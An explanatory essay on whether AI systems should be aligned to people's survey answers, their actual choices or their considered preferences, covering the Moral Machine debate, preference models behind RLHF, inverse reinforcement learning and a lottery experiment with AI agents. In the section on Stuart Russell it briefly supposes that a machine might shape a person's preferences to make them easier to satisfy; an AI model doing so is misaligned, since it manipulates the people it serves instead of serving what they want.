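# Survey Answers or Actual Behavior: Which Moral Preferences Should Guide AI

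## Two kinds of evidence about moral preferences

Companies that build AI systems must decide how their systems should handle moral questions, such as whether a chatbot may tell a comforting lie, whom a self-driving car should protect in a crash, or which patient a hospital's software should put first. A common answer is that the system should do what people want. But researchers can measure what people want in several ways, and they often get different results. The dispute is over which measure, if any, should supply the *value target*, meaning whatever developers train or instruct an AI system to match.

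Suppose a woman agrees in a poll that donated kidneys should go to whoever has waited longest. A week later, an interviewer describes two patients, a childless man who has waited seven years and a mother of two who has waited five, and she says the mother should get the kidney. Then her brother's kidneys fail. He has no children and joined the waiting list four months ago, and she gives him one of hers.

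An engineer who wanted software to rank patients as she would could build three different programs from this record: one that goes by waiting time, one that also counts children, and one that favors relatives. Two gaps separate these programs. The gap between principle and case is the difference between what she endorsed in the poll and her *case judgment*, her verdict on one described situation. The gap between case and conduct is the difference between that verdict, which required no sacrifice from her and did not affect who got a kidney, and what she did when a kidney was really at stake.

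She could have either gap without being a hypocrite. She may have meant the principle as a rule of thumb and amended it once she met a case it handled badly. She may also think that a public list should be impartial but that a sister may favor her sibling, in which case her donation isn't evidence of how she thinks the list should work.

The gaps also call for different evidence. A single survey can measure the gap between principle and case, because both sides consist of answers. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, reported an example from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide who dies in imagined self-driving-car crashes. Visitors' choices between crashes favored people of high social status, but when 585,531 of them set sliders to show how much each characteristic ought to count, the most common setting for status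 was equal treatment. These results are totals, so they don't show how many individuals contradicted themselves. The gap between case and conduct is harder to measure, because it requires a record of what people did when their choices had real consequences. The same team pointed out that no such record of consumer choices yet existed for self-driving cars.

### Stated, revealed and considered preferences

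A *stated preference* is what a person says she wants or thinks right, in a poll, an interview, a rating or a written instruction. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from choices with real consequences for the chooser or others. Case judgments are hypothetical, so they count as stated preferences, even though clicking on one of two patients may feel like choosing.

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938 because he wanted a theory of consumer behavior that did not rely on utility as a psychological quantity. He used only a shopper's purchases and the prices she faced. If she buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. With enough such observations at enough different prices, an economist can rank the baskets by her preference without asking her anything.

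The inference works only if her choices are consistent. The usual minimum is the weak axiom of revealed preference: if she picks X when Y is available, she never picks Y over X from another set that contains both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in its entry on preferences. A guest who can stay for tea or go home stays for tea. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the guest goes home. The guest has now chosen home over tea, which breaks the axiom, but the choice isn't irrational, because the guest learned something about the friend from the offer of cocaine. Moral choices probably include many such cases, because what an option means to people often depends on what else is on offer.

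Equating preferring with choosing raises a more basic difficulty: people have preferences between things they will never get to choose between. Most people will never allocate a kidney or program a self-driving car, for example. Researchers have no choices to observe in these cases, so they can only ask people what they prefer.

A *considered preference* is what a person would want after information, reflection or discussion. The philosopher Richard Arneson's demanding version, quoted in the encyclopedia entry, is what a person would prefer after thorough deliberation "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly" and without errors of reasoning. Nobody has ever fully met these conditions, and according to the entry, there is no easy way to work out a person's ideal preferences from her actual ones. Anyone who appeals to considered preferences therefore has to estimate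 them from statements or choices made under better conditions than usual.

### Why choices can mislead

Samuelson's method recovers a ranking that fits what people did. Economists usually make the further assumption, without comment, that this ranking captures what is good for people or what they would stand by. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from "normative preferences", which represent a person's actual interests. It lists five conditions under which choices are a poor guide to normative preferences: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that trade the present against the future.

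Several of these result from plain error. In surveys, American workers on average rated their own employer's stock as less risky than a diversified mutual fund, so a worker who puts all her retirement savings into company stock may be acting on that mistake rather than on a taste for risk. Inexperience can also make behavior a poor guide to preferences. New credit card holders paid five times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee one month cut the chance of paying it again the next month by a third.

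Defaults are the best-documented case. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed how employees joined their retirement savings plans. When new staff had to sign up, 25 to 43 percent were in the plan six months after being hired. When the company enrolled everyone who did not opt out, 86 to 96 percent were. If enrollment revealed a settled preference about saving, a change in paperwork should not have raised it by 50 percentage points or more.

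Temptation can make a person's choices conflict with each other. Suppose an effort reduces someone's well-being by 4 units on the day and raises it by 6 units a day later, and suppose she gives half weight to anything that is not happening today. A week ahead, she gives both the loss and the gain half weight, so the effort is worth −2 + 3 = +1 and she would commit to it. On the day itself, the loss counts in full and the sum is −4 + 3 = −1, so she backs out. She therefore reveals opposite preferences depending on whether she chooses in advance or on the day. Further observation cannot settle which preference is hers, so an economist who picks one has made a judgment about which of her choices deserve respect.

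Limited options, which are not on the list of five, also matter a good deal for moral conduct. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that a person's actions may not match her values because her surroundings constrain her or because she is trading one value off against another. For example, a parent who buys the cheapest eggs may still care about hens.

This doesn't make survey answers trustworthy. At one company in the savings research, two-thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little. A third of these said they would raise their contributions within two months, and almost none did. Beshears and colleagues argue that self-reports "can't be taken at face value" but should carry some weight, particularly where they show how confident people are in their own choices. They don't conclude that either kind of evidence should always prevail. They also recommend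 looking at choices made under better conditions, for instance by people with long experience or training, or where an employer requires every worker to state a decision by a deadline, so that no default decides for them. Most of their evidence is about how people handle their own money. They also cite American smokers, 70 percent of whom said they wanted to quit, but smoking too mostly harms the person who chooses it. Moral choices often affect someone else, which gives people more room to act out of self-interest against their own judgment. Evidence on moral conduct is needed to show whether they do so, and how far.

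### A loosely used word

Many writers do not keep to these definitions. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, a laboratory study of how people choose between bundles of goods, follows the strict rule that only revealed preferences "refer to immediate, actual choices". But Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, wrote of "preferences revealed by the Moral Machine", although the crashes were hypothetical. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, also called these responses "revealed preferences" while disputing what they showed. In their reply, the Moral Machine team instead described the same data as "stated" preferences based on hypothetical choices.

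Research on language models' own preferences has the same split. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses "stated" preferences to mean the general principles a model gives and "revealed" preferences to mean its decisions in concrete scenarios. These terms properly describe the gap between what a model says it would do in a given case and what it does, but the paper uses them for the gap between a model's principles and its answers about cases. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) keeps the stricter sense, since its models have to carry out the tasks they pick. Readers should therefore check whether a claim that stated and revealed preferences diverge is based on actual behavior.

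A thumbs-up for a chatbot's reply is a borderline case. It is a rating, and so a statement, but the user gives it during real use, about an answer she asked for and may act on, and usually without thinking about principles. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, put such approval on the "revealed" side and contrast it with people's stated wish for accurate and honest AI. That is defensible as long as one remembers that a thumbs-up requires little of the user. It shows what pleased someone at that moment, which is less than a purchase or a donated kidney shows.

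### How a preference reaches an AI system

Evidence about preferences can enter a system as text or as data. The text is a *behavior specification*, a developer's written account of how its AI should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Its writers include a poll finding only if they find it persuasive, and they must then choose the wording, exceptions and order of priority. The woman's poll answer would be easy to include as a sentence telling the system to rank patients by time waited. Developers can then use the text in training, for example by having human raters or another model grade replies against it.

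In the data route, developers fit a statistical model, called a *preference model*, to people's choices or ratings instead of writing a rule. The model predicts which option people would prefer. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), used this approach to study who should get a kidney transplant. They showed participants pairs of hypothetical patients described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, life years the transplant would add, and drinks per day before diagnosis. Participants made 60 choices per session, and the researchers used them to estimate how much weight each person gave each feature.

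The calculation they used to score the patients is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score, here the sum of the patient's features multiplied by their weights, and makes the probability of choosing A depend only on how far A's score exceeds B's:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sum of weight × feature difference))

Each difference is A's value minus B's. When the scores are equal, the sum is zero and the probability of choosing A is one half. As A's score rises above B's, the probability approaches 1 without reaching it. Equivalently, the sum equals the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A.

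Suppose patient A would gain 10 more years of life than patient B, B has 2 more dependents than A, and they are otherwise alike. The weights here are invented for illustration.

| Feature | A minus B | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | +10 | 0.08 | +0.8 |
| Dependents | −2 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Sum | | | +0.2 |

A leads by 0.2, and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)) is about 0.55, so the model predicts that this person chooses A about 55 percent of the time. The weights also imply that one dependent offsets 0.3 / 0.08 = 3.75 years of life. If B had a third extra dependent, the sum would fall to −0.1 and A's chance would be about 48 percent.

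The person never stated that exchange rate and might be appalled to see it. The 55 percent is also ambiguous. It could describe someone who is torn, or someone who was tired and clicked carelessly. If the researchers had pooled many people's answers, it could describe a population split 55 to 45 in which every member was certain. Software that always picks the higher score would treat all these cases alike and give A the kidney every time.

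The formula also doesn't depend on where the choices came from. It works the same way on hypothetical clicks, real purchases and thumbs-up ratings, so the weights reflect whichever of these the person assembling the data includes. Keswani and colleagues also asked participants who finished all five sessions to rank the features by importance. The extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?* calls the weights estimated from choices "revealed" to distinguish them from these self-reports, even though the patients were all imaginary.

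Chatbots learn from comparisons in much the same way, except that usually a neural network, rather than a short list of weighted features, scores each reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, and developers fit a preference model to the comparisons, then train the chatbot to produce replies that the model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

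There are four competing positions on what should go into the text and the data. The first is that developers should ask the public what machines should do and give the answers weight, since people who reject a machine's ethics may refuse the machine, as Awad and colleagues argued in 2018. The second is that developers should learn from what people choose. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) is one of the experiments that support this view, and it found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI more effectively by choosing than by writing instructions. The third is that developers should look for considered preferences, which are what people would want once they had the facts and had thought or talked the question through. The fourth, held by Kazeev and Phan, is that developers should aim for standards they defend by argument rather than for aggregated preferences. The standard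 Kazeev and Phan defend is competence within the bounds of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

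## The case for asking people what machines should do

People who dislike a machine's ethics can refuse to use it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2020), in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, call this the "ethical opt-out" and base their case for surveys on it. They ask readers to imagine that ethicists agree self-driving cars should always minimize total harm, even when that endangers the car's own passengers. This rule would save the most lives if everyone rode in such cars. But many buyers might not want a car that could sacrifice them, and the rule can't prevent any deaths if nobody buys the cars.

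Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary cars kill 100 people a year in a city. Cars that minimize total harm would cut the toll to 10 if everyone switched, but only 20 percent of drivers will buy one. Cars that favor their passengers would cut it only to 20, but 60 percent of drivers will buy one. If deaths fall in proportion to the share of drivers who switch, the harm-minimizing car saves 18 lives a year and the passenger-favoring car saves 48. Someone who cares only about the death toll therefore has a reason to find out what buyers will accept. Rahwan argued in an interview for the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* that even a strict utilitarian should heed public intuitions, because offending them may delay a technology that saves lives.

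People can also refuse by declining to register as organ donors or, in American states that elect judges, by voting for candidates who vow not to use sentencing algorithms. Bonnefon and colleagues argue that someone must first learn what people find acceptable, whether developers then give way to such objections or try to talk people out of them. They take no position on which of the two developers should do.

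This argument gives people weight only to the extent that they can refuse the machine. A pedestrian can't opt out of other people's self-driving cars, and a defendant can't decline a risk score, though both may suffer from a bad rule. The argument also assumes that survey answers predict refusal, but how well they do depends a good deal on the question. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) describes early studies in which people answering as citizens wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, while people answering as consumers wanted cars that put passengers first, so a company that asked people only as citizens would misjudge its sales.

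Asking about fatal crashes would also undermine the argument if it frightened people away from self-driving cars. Bonnefon and colleagues tested this on 264 Americans who had never heard of dilemmas about such crashes. Half read three dilemmas before answering questions about the cars, and half answered first. The two groups did not differ detectably in how safe they thought the cars were or how likely they were to buy one, though a sample of this size could miss a small effect.

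### A say for those affected

Whether or not asking people helps sales, they arguably have a right to a say in how a machine distributes harm, because it makes that choice on their behalf. In the Moral Machine paper, Awad and colleagues wrote that neither engineers nor ethicists should settle the ethics of self-driving cars by themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues added that the public should have a voice before the first car faces a real dilemma.

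Quartz's *Should your driverless car kill you to save a child* gives a more individual version of this case. In its "tunnel problem", a child trips in front of a car about to enter a narrow tunnel, and the car can spare either the child or its passenger. The article argues that designers who decide in advance what the car will do practice "paternalism by design", because they take a deeply personal moral decision away from the person in the car. It compares designers to health workers, who have to recognize the limits of their moral authority over patients.

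The comparison is only partly convincing. A patient who refuses treatment mostly risks her own life, but a passenger who sets her car to protect her above everyone else also risks the child's. If people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so should the child and the child's parents. That favors asking everyone who uses the roads over letting each owner choose a setting.

A survey still gives people only a small say. Respondents don't choose the questions, usually don't hear opposing arguments, and can't hold anyone to the result. Good polling may satisfy people who only want to avoid a boycott, but those who think the public has a right to decide should want more, such as a vote or an organized public discussion.

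### Questions that conduct cannot answer

Unlike observation, surveys can also cover situations that nobody has faced. Rahwan and colleagues explain why this matters with the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people can most easily shape a technology when they know least about its effects. They cite genetically modified foods, which companies brought to market in the 1990s without anticipating the public's objections. The resulting mistrust has lasted for 30 years. Rahwan and colleagues admit that nobody can know whether earlier studies would have prevented it.

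Human behavior is also not always the right standard for a machine. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) considered the objection that stated preferences are too far removed from real actions, and that a driving simulator would show what people actually do. They agreed about the simulator, but called the behavior of human drivers "irrelevant" to their purpose. Drivers in a crash act on reflex because they have only a fraction of a second. Engineers have no reason to copy those reflexes, because they can program a car months ahead to do what people would want on calm reflection.

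This reply works well for split-second crashes, where behavior mostly reflects panic, but less well where people have time to think, as they do before donating a kidney. Their behavior in those cases may express a conviction that their survey answers didn't reflect.

Rahwan and colleagues treat people's unfamiliarity with future technology as a serious threat to their method. People often mispredict their own feelings even about situations they know well, so they may do worse with a machine they have never used. The researchers also can't check the answers against behavior until the technology exists, and it may never exist in the form they described.

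### How the Moral Machine worked

The Moral Machine is the largest attempt to ask the public such questions. Awad and colleagues opened its website in June 2016, later translated the site into nine languages besides English, and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

A visitor sees two drawings of the same accident. A self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five members from a cast of 20, which includes a boy, an elderly woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. The site asks what the car should do, and the visitor clicks on one of the two outcomes. She can't choose to toss a coin or treat the groups alike.

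A session consists of 13 crashes. Two crashes test each of six factors: species, number of lives, age, sex, physical fitness and social status. The remaining crash is random. In an age crash, for example, the software pairs each character with an older one of the same sex, so a boy on one side might face an elderly man on the other. The software also varies three other factors in every crash: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether a group is riding in the car or crossing the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Together these nine factors allow about 26 million different crashes.

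This design lets the researchers compare the nine considerations against each other, whereas an ordinary survey can handle only two or three at a time. They wanted millions of visitors because no one person could judge more than a tiny share of the possible crashes.

### What the 0.49 for age means

The researchers measured the influence of each factor with the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE). For age, this is how much more likely visitors are to spare a group when its members are younger rather than older, averaged over the possible combinations of the other factors:

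AMCE for age = average of [P(spare the group if younger) − P(spare the group if older)]

To calculate it, the researchers recorded the two groups in each crash separately, marking a group 1 if the visitor spared it and 0 if not. They corrected for combinations that the software showed more often than others, then subtracted the average for older groups from the average for younger groups.

The result for age was 0.49, which is the difference between the probabilities of sparing the younger and older groups. Exactly one of the two groups survived each age crash, so visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. "Younger" is relative, because the crashes also set children against adults and adults against elderly people.

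The 0.49 is not the share of people who favor the young. Like any pooled figure, it also can't show whether individual visitors were torn or were certain but disagreed with one another.

The number also depends on which comparisons the researchers include. They later added some crashes between similar groups, such as young against young, but left them out of the main results. If such crashes made up half of the age data, half of the young groups would have a survival rate of 0.5 instead of 0.745. The average survival rate would fall to about 0.62 for young groups and rise to about 0.38 for older groups. The AMCE would then fall by half, to about 0.245, even though no visitor had changed her mind. An engineer therefore can't program a car to use the figure as the weight that the public puts on youth.

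Along with sparing the young, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Visitors had a moderate preference for sparing pedestrians who crossed legally, and weaker ones for sparing women, fit people, and pedestrians over passengers. The AMCE for letting the car stay on course was 0.06, a split of about 53 to 47.

Among the 492,921 people who also described themselves in a survey, the researchers compared men with women, older people with younger, richer with poorer, more educated with less educated, conservative with progressive, and religious with nonreligious. None of these groups reversed any of the nine preferences, though the strength of the preferences differed considerably between countries.

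The visitors were not a representative sample, however. They chose to come to the site, and most of those who described themselves were men, had been to college, and were in their 20s or 30s. The researchers reweighted their American data to match census figures on sex, age, income and education, and the direction and order of the effects held except for the preference between pedestrians and passengers. But neither reweighting nor a huge sample can correct for whatever made someone want to visit such a site. The estimate for age is very precise, with a standard error of 0.0008, but it describes only the people who came.

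Awad and colleagues suggested that their sample may resemble the tech-savvy people who will adopt self-driving cars first. If so, the sample suits the argument from acceptance, which concerns likely buyers, but is less suited to the argument from legitimacy, because an elderly pedestrian who has never heard of the website has as much at stake as anyone.

### What the researchers concluded

Awad and colleagues argued that officials who go against a strong public preference should know that they are doing so. A government that forbids cars to consider age, as a German ethics commission recommended, has to explain its reasons and prepare for the anger that will follow when a car kills a child to spare an adult. The researchers did not propose programming their results into cars. They wrote that policymakers need not follow public opinion on sparing children, and that their data were not the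 final word on what societies prefer. In the supplement, they added that they did not endorse valuing any human above another.

In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad and colleagues opposed deciding what machines should do by referendum. They wanted experts to make the rules, using public preferences as information and sometimes as a tiebreaker when the experts couldn't agree.

The original paper sometimes uses bolder language. It describes the three strongest preferences as possible "building blocks" for machine ethics, and describes a hoped-for future with machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences". In context, though, the building blocks are for discussion, and the machines would follow preferences that a community has decided on together. A developer who trained a system directly on the clicks would go beyond what the researchers recommended.

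### Would people rather treat everyone equally?

Bigman and Gray argued in *Nature* that the Moral Machine could hardly detect a wish for equality because it forced visitors to choose whom to kill. In their main study, they randomly assigned 2,352 Americans and Britons to one of two surveys. In one, participants chose, for instance, whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. The other also let them choose to treat both groups' lives equally.

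The forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's results, which suggests that its findings were not just a product of its unusual visitors. But the answers changed when people could also choose to treat both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent saved the women, but 97.9 percent chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80 percent chose equal treatment of children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

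Bigman and Gray also asked what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made visitors choose between Black and white pedestrians. The results might have shown a racial bias, but few people would conclude that the public wants cars that discriminate by race. They argued that the same caution applies to age, sex and status.

In their reply, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording. The two unequal options contained the word "kill" and the equal option didn't. The equal policy would sound much worse if it were described as "indiscriminately" killing children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray's second study had used a more neutral option, under which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. In that study, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the main study for half of the questions.

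The wording probably inflated the equality answers, but it can't account for most of them. With the neutral wording, 92.6 percent still wanted cars to ignore sex, 88.8 percent fitness and 84.7 percent status. Even after the largest drop, 27 points, a slight majority would still want cars to treat young and old equally. Part of the drop may also be due to the participants rather than the wording, because the second study recruited different people, through an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

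Awad and colleagues also let visitors use sliders to set how much each factor should count, with the middle position meaning equality. Most settings for age still favored the young, and visitors also favored humans, larger groups and people who cross legally. Equality was the most common setting for sex, fitness, status, passengers versus pedestrians, and staying on course.

This evidence is flawed too, because each slider started at a position that the software had estimated from the visitor's earlier choices. Someone who had mostly spared the young found the age slider already on the side of the young, and had to move it to the middle to express a belief in equality. Answers tend to stay near the starting point, so the sliders may overstate how far people endorsed their earlier choices. The researchers found the same pattern among visitors who had moved the slider in question, but the starting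 point may have led even those visitors to stop short of the middle.

| Factor | Forced choice on the Moral Machine | Equal treatment offered by Bigman and Gray | Moral Machine sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | More lives | More lives | More lives |
| Sex | Women, weakly | Equal (97.9%, then 92.6% with neutral wording) | Equal |
| Social status | Higher status | Equal (84.7% with neutral wording) | Equal |
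| Age | Younger, about 75 to 25 | Equal (about 80%) | Younger |
| Legal crossing | Legal, moderately | Equal, then legal (53.1%) with neutral wording | Legal |

All three methods support saving more lives. People choose equal treatment of the sexes, and of rich and poor, when they have that option. A developer who gave a car the Moral Machine's preference for high-status people would therefore be following a result that the site's own visitors rejected. Age is the difficult case because the answer depends on the method.

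In Bigman and Gray's third study, 993 Americans chose between a car that considered only the situation, such as the number of lives, and a car that also considered personal features such as age, sex and status. Of these, 89.9 percent chose the situation-only car. But this doesn't settle whether people want cars to ignore every personal feature, because the alternative bundled those features together. A person who wanted cars to protect children but was appalled at favoring the rich would also have chosen the situation-only car.

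The results may disagree partly because Bigman and Gray asked people for a general policy, while the Moral Machine collected verdicts on particular crashes. Someone writing a rule should probably give more weight to the policy answers, which are about rules. Someone trying to predict public anger after a crash may learn more from the verdicts, because the public will be reacting to a particular victim, such as a child.

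### Crash dilemmas and ordinary driving

Some critics think engineers can learn very little from asking people about driverless-car dilemmas. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* calls them "too contrived to be of practical use" and argues they should inform neither engineering nor policy. Stanford CIS (2015) gives a technical reason. Safety systems sometimes detect objects that don't exist and miss objects that do. A car can't reliably determine how many people are in the next vehicle or what condition they are in, or accurately predict how much harm a maneuver will cause. The same article, on the robotics news site Robohub, recommends general rules for emergencies, such as slowing down, avoiding people and staying in the lane. A later proposal, *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, would judge cars on whether their everyday driving is safe, predictable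 and explainable, among other qualities.

Awad and colleagues concede much of this. Their crash scenarios assume that the car identifies everyone correctly and knows who will die, which they call "technologically unrealistic". They answer that the same trade-offs occur in ordinary driving, on a smaller scale. When a car travels between a truck and a cyclist, every inch of room it leaves on one side shifts a little risk from one party to another, and over millions of miles these shifts add up to deaths.

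Bonnefon and colleagues illustrate this with ordinary cars that kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Program A would reduce these deaths to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and program B to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs save 80 lives, but A cuts passenger deaths by 81 percent and cyclist deaths by 75 percent, while B cuts passenger deaths by 99 percent and cyclist deaths by only 5 percent. A company that sells cars to passengers might prefer B. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that regulators have dealt with such a trade-off before. Many banned bull bars, the metal grilles on the front of some vehicles, because they did disproportionate harm to pedestrians and to people in other vehicles.

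The example shows that engineers make moral choices when they program cars for ordinary driving, whether or not they think of them that way. It doesn't show that the Moral Machine can guide those choices, and Awad and colleagues themselves call its data only a starting point. The balance between people inside and outside the car matters most for everyday risk, but visitors had only a weak preference about it, and this was the one result that did not hold up when the researchers reweighted their American data. Visitors had a much stronger preference for sparing the young, but a car will often be unable to judge age in an emergency. It would be more useful to an engineer if researchers asked passengers and cyclists directly about programs A and B.

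In other fields, researchers can ask about something close to the actual decision. Bonnefon and colleagues compare two American programs that used points to match kidney donors with patients. One gave a patient 2 points for being 17 or younger and 3 for being at the same medical center as the donor. The other gave 100 and 25 points for the same criteria. Most people can understand these scores and say which they find fairer, so a survey doesn't need a scenario about runaway vehicles.

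Criminal sentencing is harder to ask about. COMPAS is a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. An analysis found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, it had wrongly predicted reoffending for 38 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Correcting this disparity involves a tradeoff, because when two groups reoffend at different rates, a score can't both mean the same thing for each group and produce the same error rates. Few people could weigh that tradeoff after reading a one-sentence description, and Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to find a good way to explain it.

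## The case for learning from what people choose

A survey respondent can say that people should give a tenth of their income to the poor without giving up any money herself. If she actually gives a tenth of hers, she has less to spend on herself, so her donation shows, as her answer alone did not, how much of her own comfort she will trade for other people's.

Choices are also harder to fake than survey answers because people have to give something up to make them. People like to look good to an interviewer, a tendency known as social desirability bias, and a generous answer is an easy way to do so. Some may exaggerate on purpose. A cyclist who knows that a poll will set the rules for self-driving cars has a reason to call any risk to cyclists intolerable, even if she accepts some on her own commute. Both advantages shrink when a choice requires little sacrifice or is made in public. Someone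 may put five dollars in a collection box because her colleagues are watching, and faking a click takes almost no effort.

Choices can also convey knowledge that people can't put into words. Drivers constantly trade speed against safety, but few could say how many seconds of delay they would accept to give a cyclist another foot of room. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as their example of a task where it is hard to write down how to balance competing aims, and proposed that software learn the balance from an expert's demonstration. People leave things out of even simple requests. In an example from *Should I State or Should I Show?*, a traveler asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. She never mentioned layovers, but her past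 bookings might have shown that she pays to avoid them.

### Working backward from behavior to goals

In reinforcement learning, developers write a *reward function*, a rule that scores what the software does, and the software learns which behavior earns the highest score. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the software instead observes behavior and estimates a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the case where the observed behavior is optimal. They described all the reward functions under which a given pattern of behavior would be optimal and gave three algorithms for finding one.

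Suppose a driver can reach work in 20 minutes on a road past a primary school, or in 25 minutes on a road that avoids it. She takes the longer road every morning. If she cares only about time and the danger to children, and chooses the best option by her own standards, then avoiding the school is worth at least 5 minutes to her. One week, roadworks add 7 minutes to the longer road, and she drives past the school instead. An observer can infer that avoiding it is worth at most 12 minutes to her, even though she has never told anyone this and may not know it herself.

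If software estimated how much she values avoiding schools, instead of merely copying her one commute, it could plan a route in a city she has never visited. It could also do better than she does, for example by finding a road that is both quick and safe.

But the estimate of 5 to 12 minutes depends on her choosing well. If she takes the longer road out of habit, or because she doesn't know about the shorter one, her commute doesn't show how much she cares about children.

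### Learning from bad conduct without copying it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, bases a general proposal for AI design on learning from behavior. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives three principles. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behavior. He relies on behavior partly because people may not be able to articulate what they value.

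In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) uses "behavior" broadly, counting commands, requests and inaction as evidence of preferences, along with choices. In his view, a machine should interpret what a person says the same way it interprets what she buys, by working out which preferences would have led her to say or buy it.

In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) argued that a robot that learns from people need not copy their bad behavior, because it would try to understand their motives and might even help them resist it. His example is a passport official who takes bribes to feed his family and send his children to school. A robot that learned from him would help him send his children to school without stealing. It would also have to respect everyone else's preferences, presumably including those of the travelers who pay the bribes.

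Russell treats mistakes in a similar way. The Go champion Lee Sedol made a move that lost him a game against a computer, but he didn't want to lose. A machine that assumed he was perfectly rational would conclude that he wanted to lose. Russell therefore wants machines to have a model of human thinking that includes its limits, though he admits such a model would be very complicated.

He also wants the person and the machine to cooperate. In what he calls an *assistance game*, the machine has to satisfy preferences that the person knows and it doesn't. Because she knows that the machine is learning from her, she may act in order to teach it, and the machine should allow for that. This makes learning more efficient, but it also loses some of the advantage of observing conduct, since a person who knows that a machine is watching can act in ways that misrepresent her preferences.

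Russell lists several problems he has not solved. Some people have evil preferences. Preferences also change, so a machine must decide whether to serve what a person wants in 2022 or what she will want in 2035. It might also shape her preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

The bribery example also hides a difficulty, because Russell tells the audience the official's motive. The official could take the same bribes to save for a sports car, or out of fear of a boss who demanded a share, so a robot that saw only the bribes might guess the wrong motive and help him with the wrong thing.

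### An experiment with lotteries

Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang, economists at Monash University, tested whether people convey their preferences to an AI better by choosing or by writing instructions. They recruited American adults online between February and April 2026. They excluded six people whose instructions were useless and, to ensure that people had written their own instructions, 23 who had pasted in text, leaving 267 participants.

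Each participant first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. Some were easy because one lottery was clearly better. Others were hard because the average payments were similar, and six tested for a common kind of inconsistency. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries on their behalf. They could see their earlier choices as they wrote, and they had to spend at least a minute writing. Finally, they made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. The researchers paid out one lottery at random, selected by either the participant or an AI agent, so participants had a reason to choose sincerely and to write good instructions.

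For each participant, Ellis and Huang set up two agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They gave one the participant's first 13 choices and the other only the instructions. The agents given choices correctly predicted 74 percent of the later choices, compared with 71 percent for those given only the instructions.

The difference of three percentage points is less than half a question out of 13. But an agent given no information about the participant scored 65 percent, so the choices added 9 points to that baseline and the instructions added 6. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, scored 75 percent, which suggests that the agent given the choices used them about as well as economists could.

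An agent needed only two of a participant's choices to match the average score of the instructions, as long as both were hard choices or both came from the inconsistency tests. Two easy choices raised the score only to 68 percent, presumably because nearly everyone makes the same easy choices.

The instructions seem to have done worse because people had trouble writing them. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for those Claude wrote based on a participant's first 13 choices. An agent that followed Claude's instructions scored 73 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from the score of the agent that saw the choices themselves. Text can therefore carry about as much information as the choices do. But Claude had to see the choices before it could describe them, so this doesn't mean that statements can replace choices. Not every model wrote good instructions,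 either. Those by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 led to a score of 71 percent, no better than people's own, although GPT-5.4 reached 74 percent when it followed Claude's.

Choices worked better for 46 percent of participants and instructions for 28 percent, with ties for the rest. The advantage of choices was largest among people who showed the inconsistency the researchers were testing for. For example, someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller one. Under standard economic theory, her preference shouldn't change, because both chances have been divided by four.

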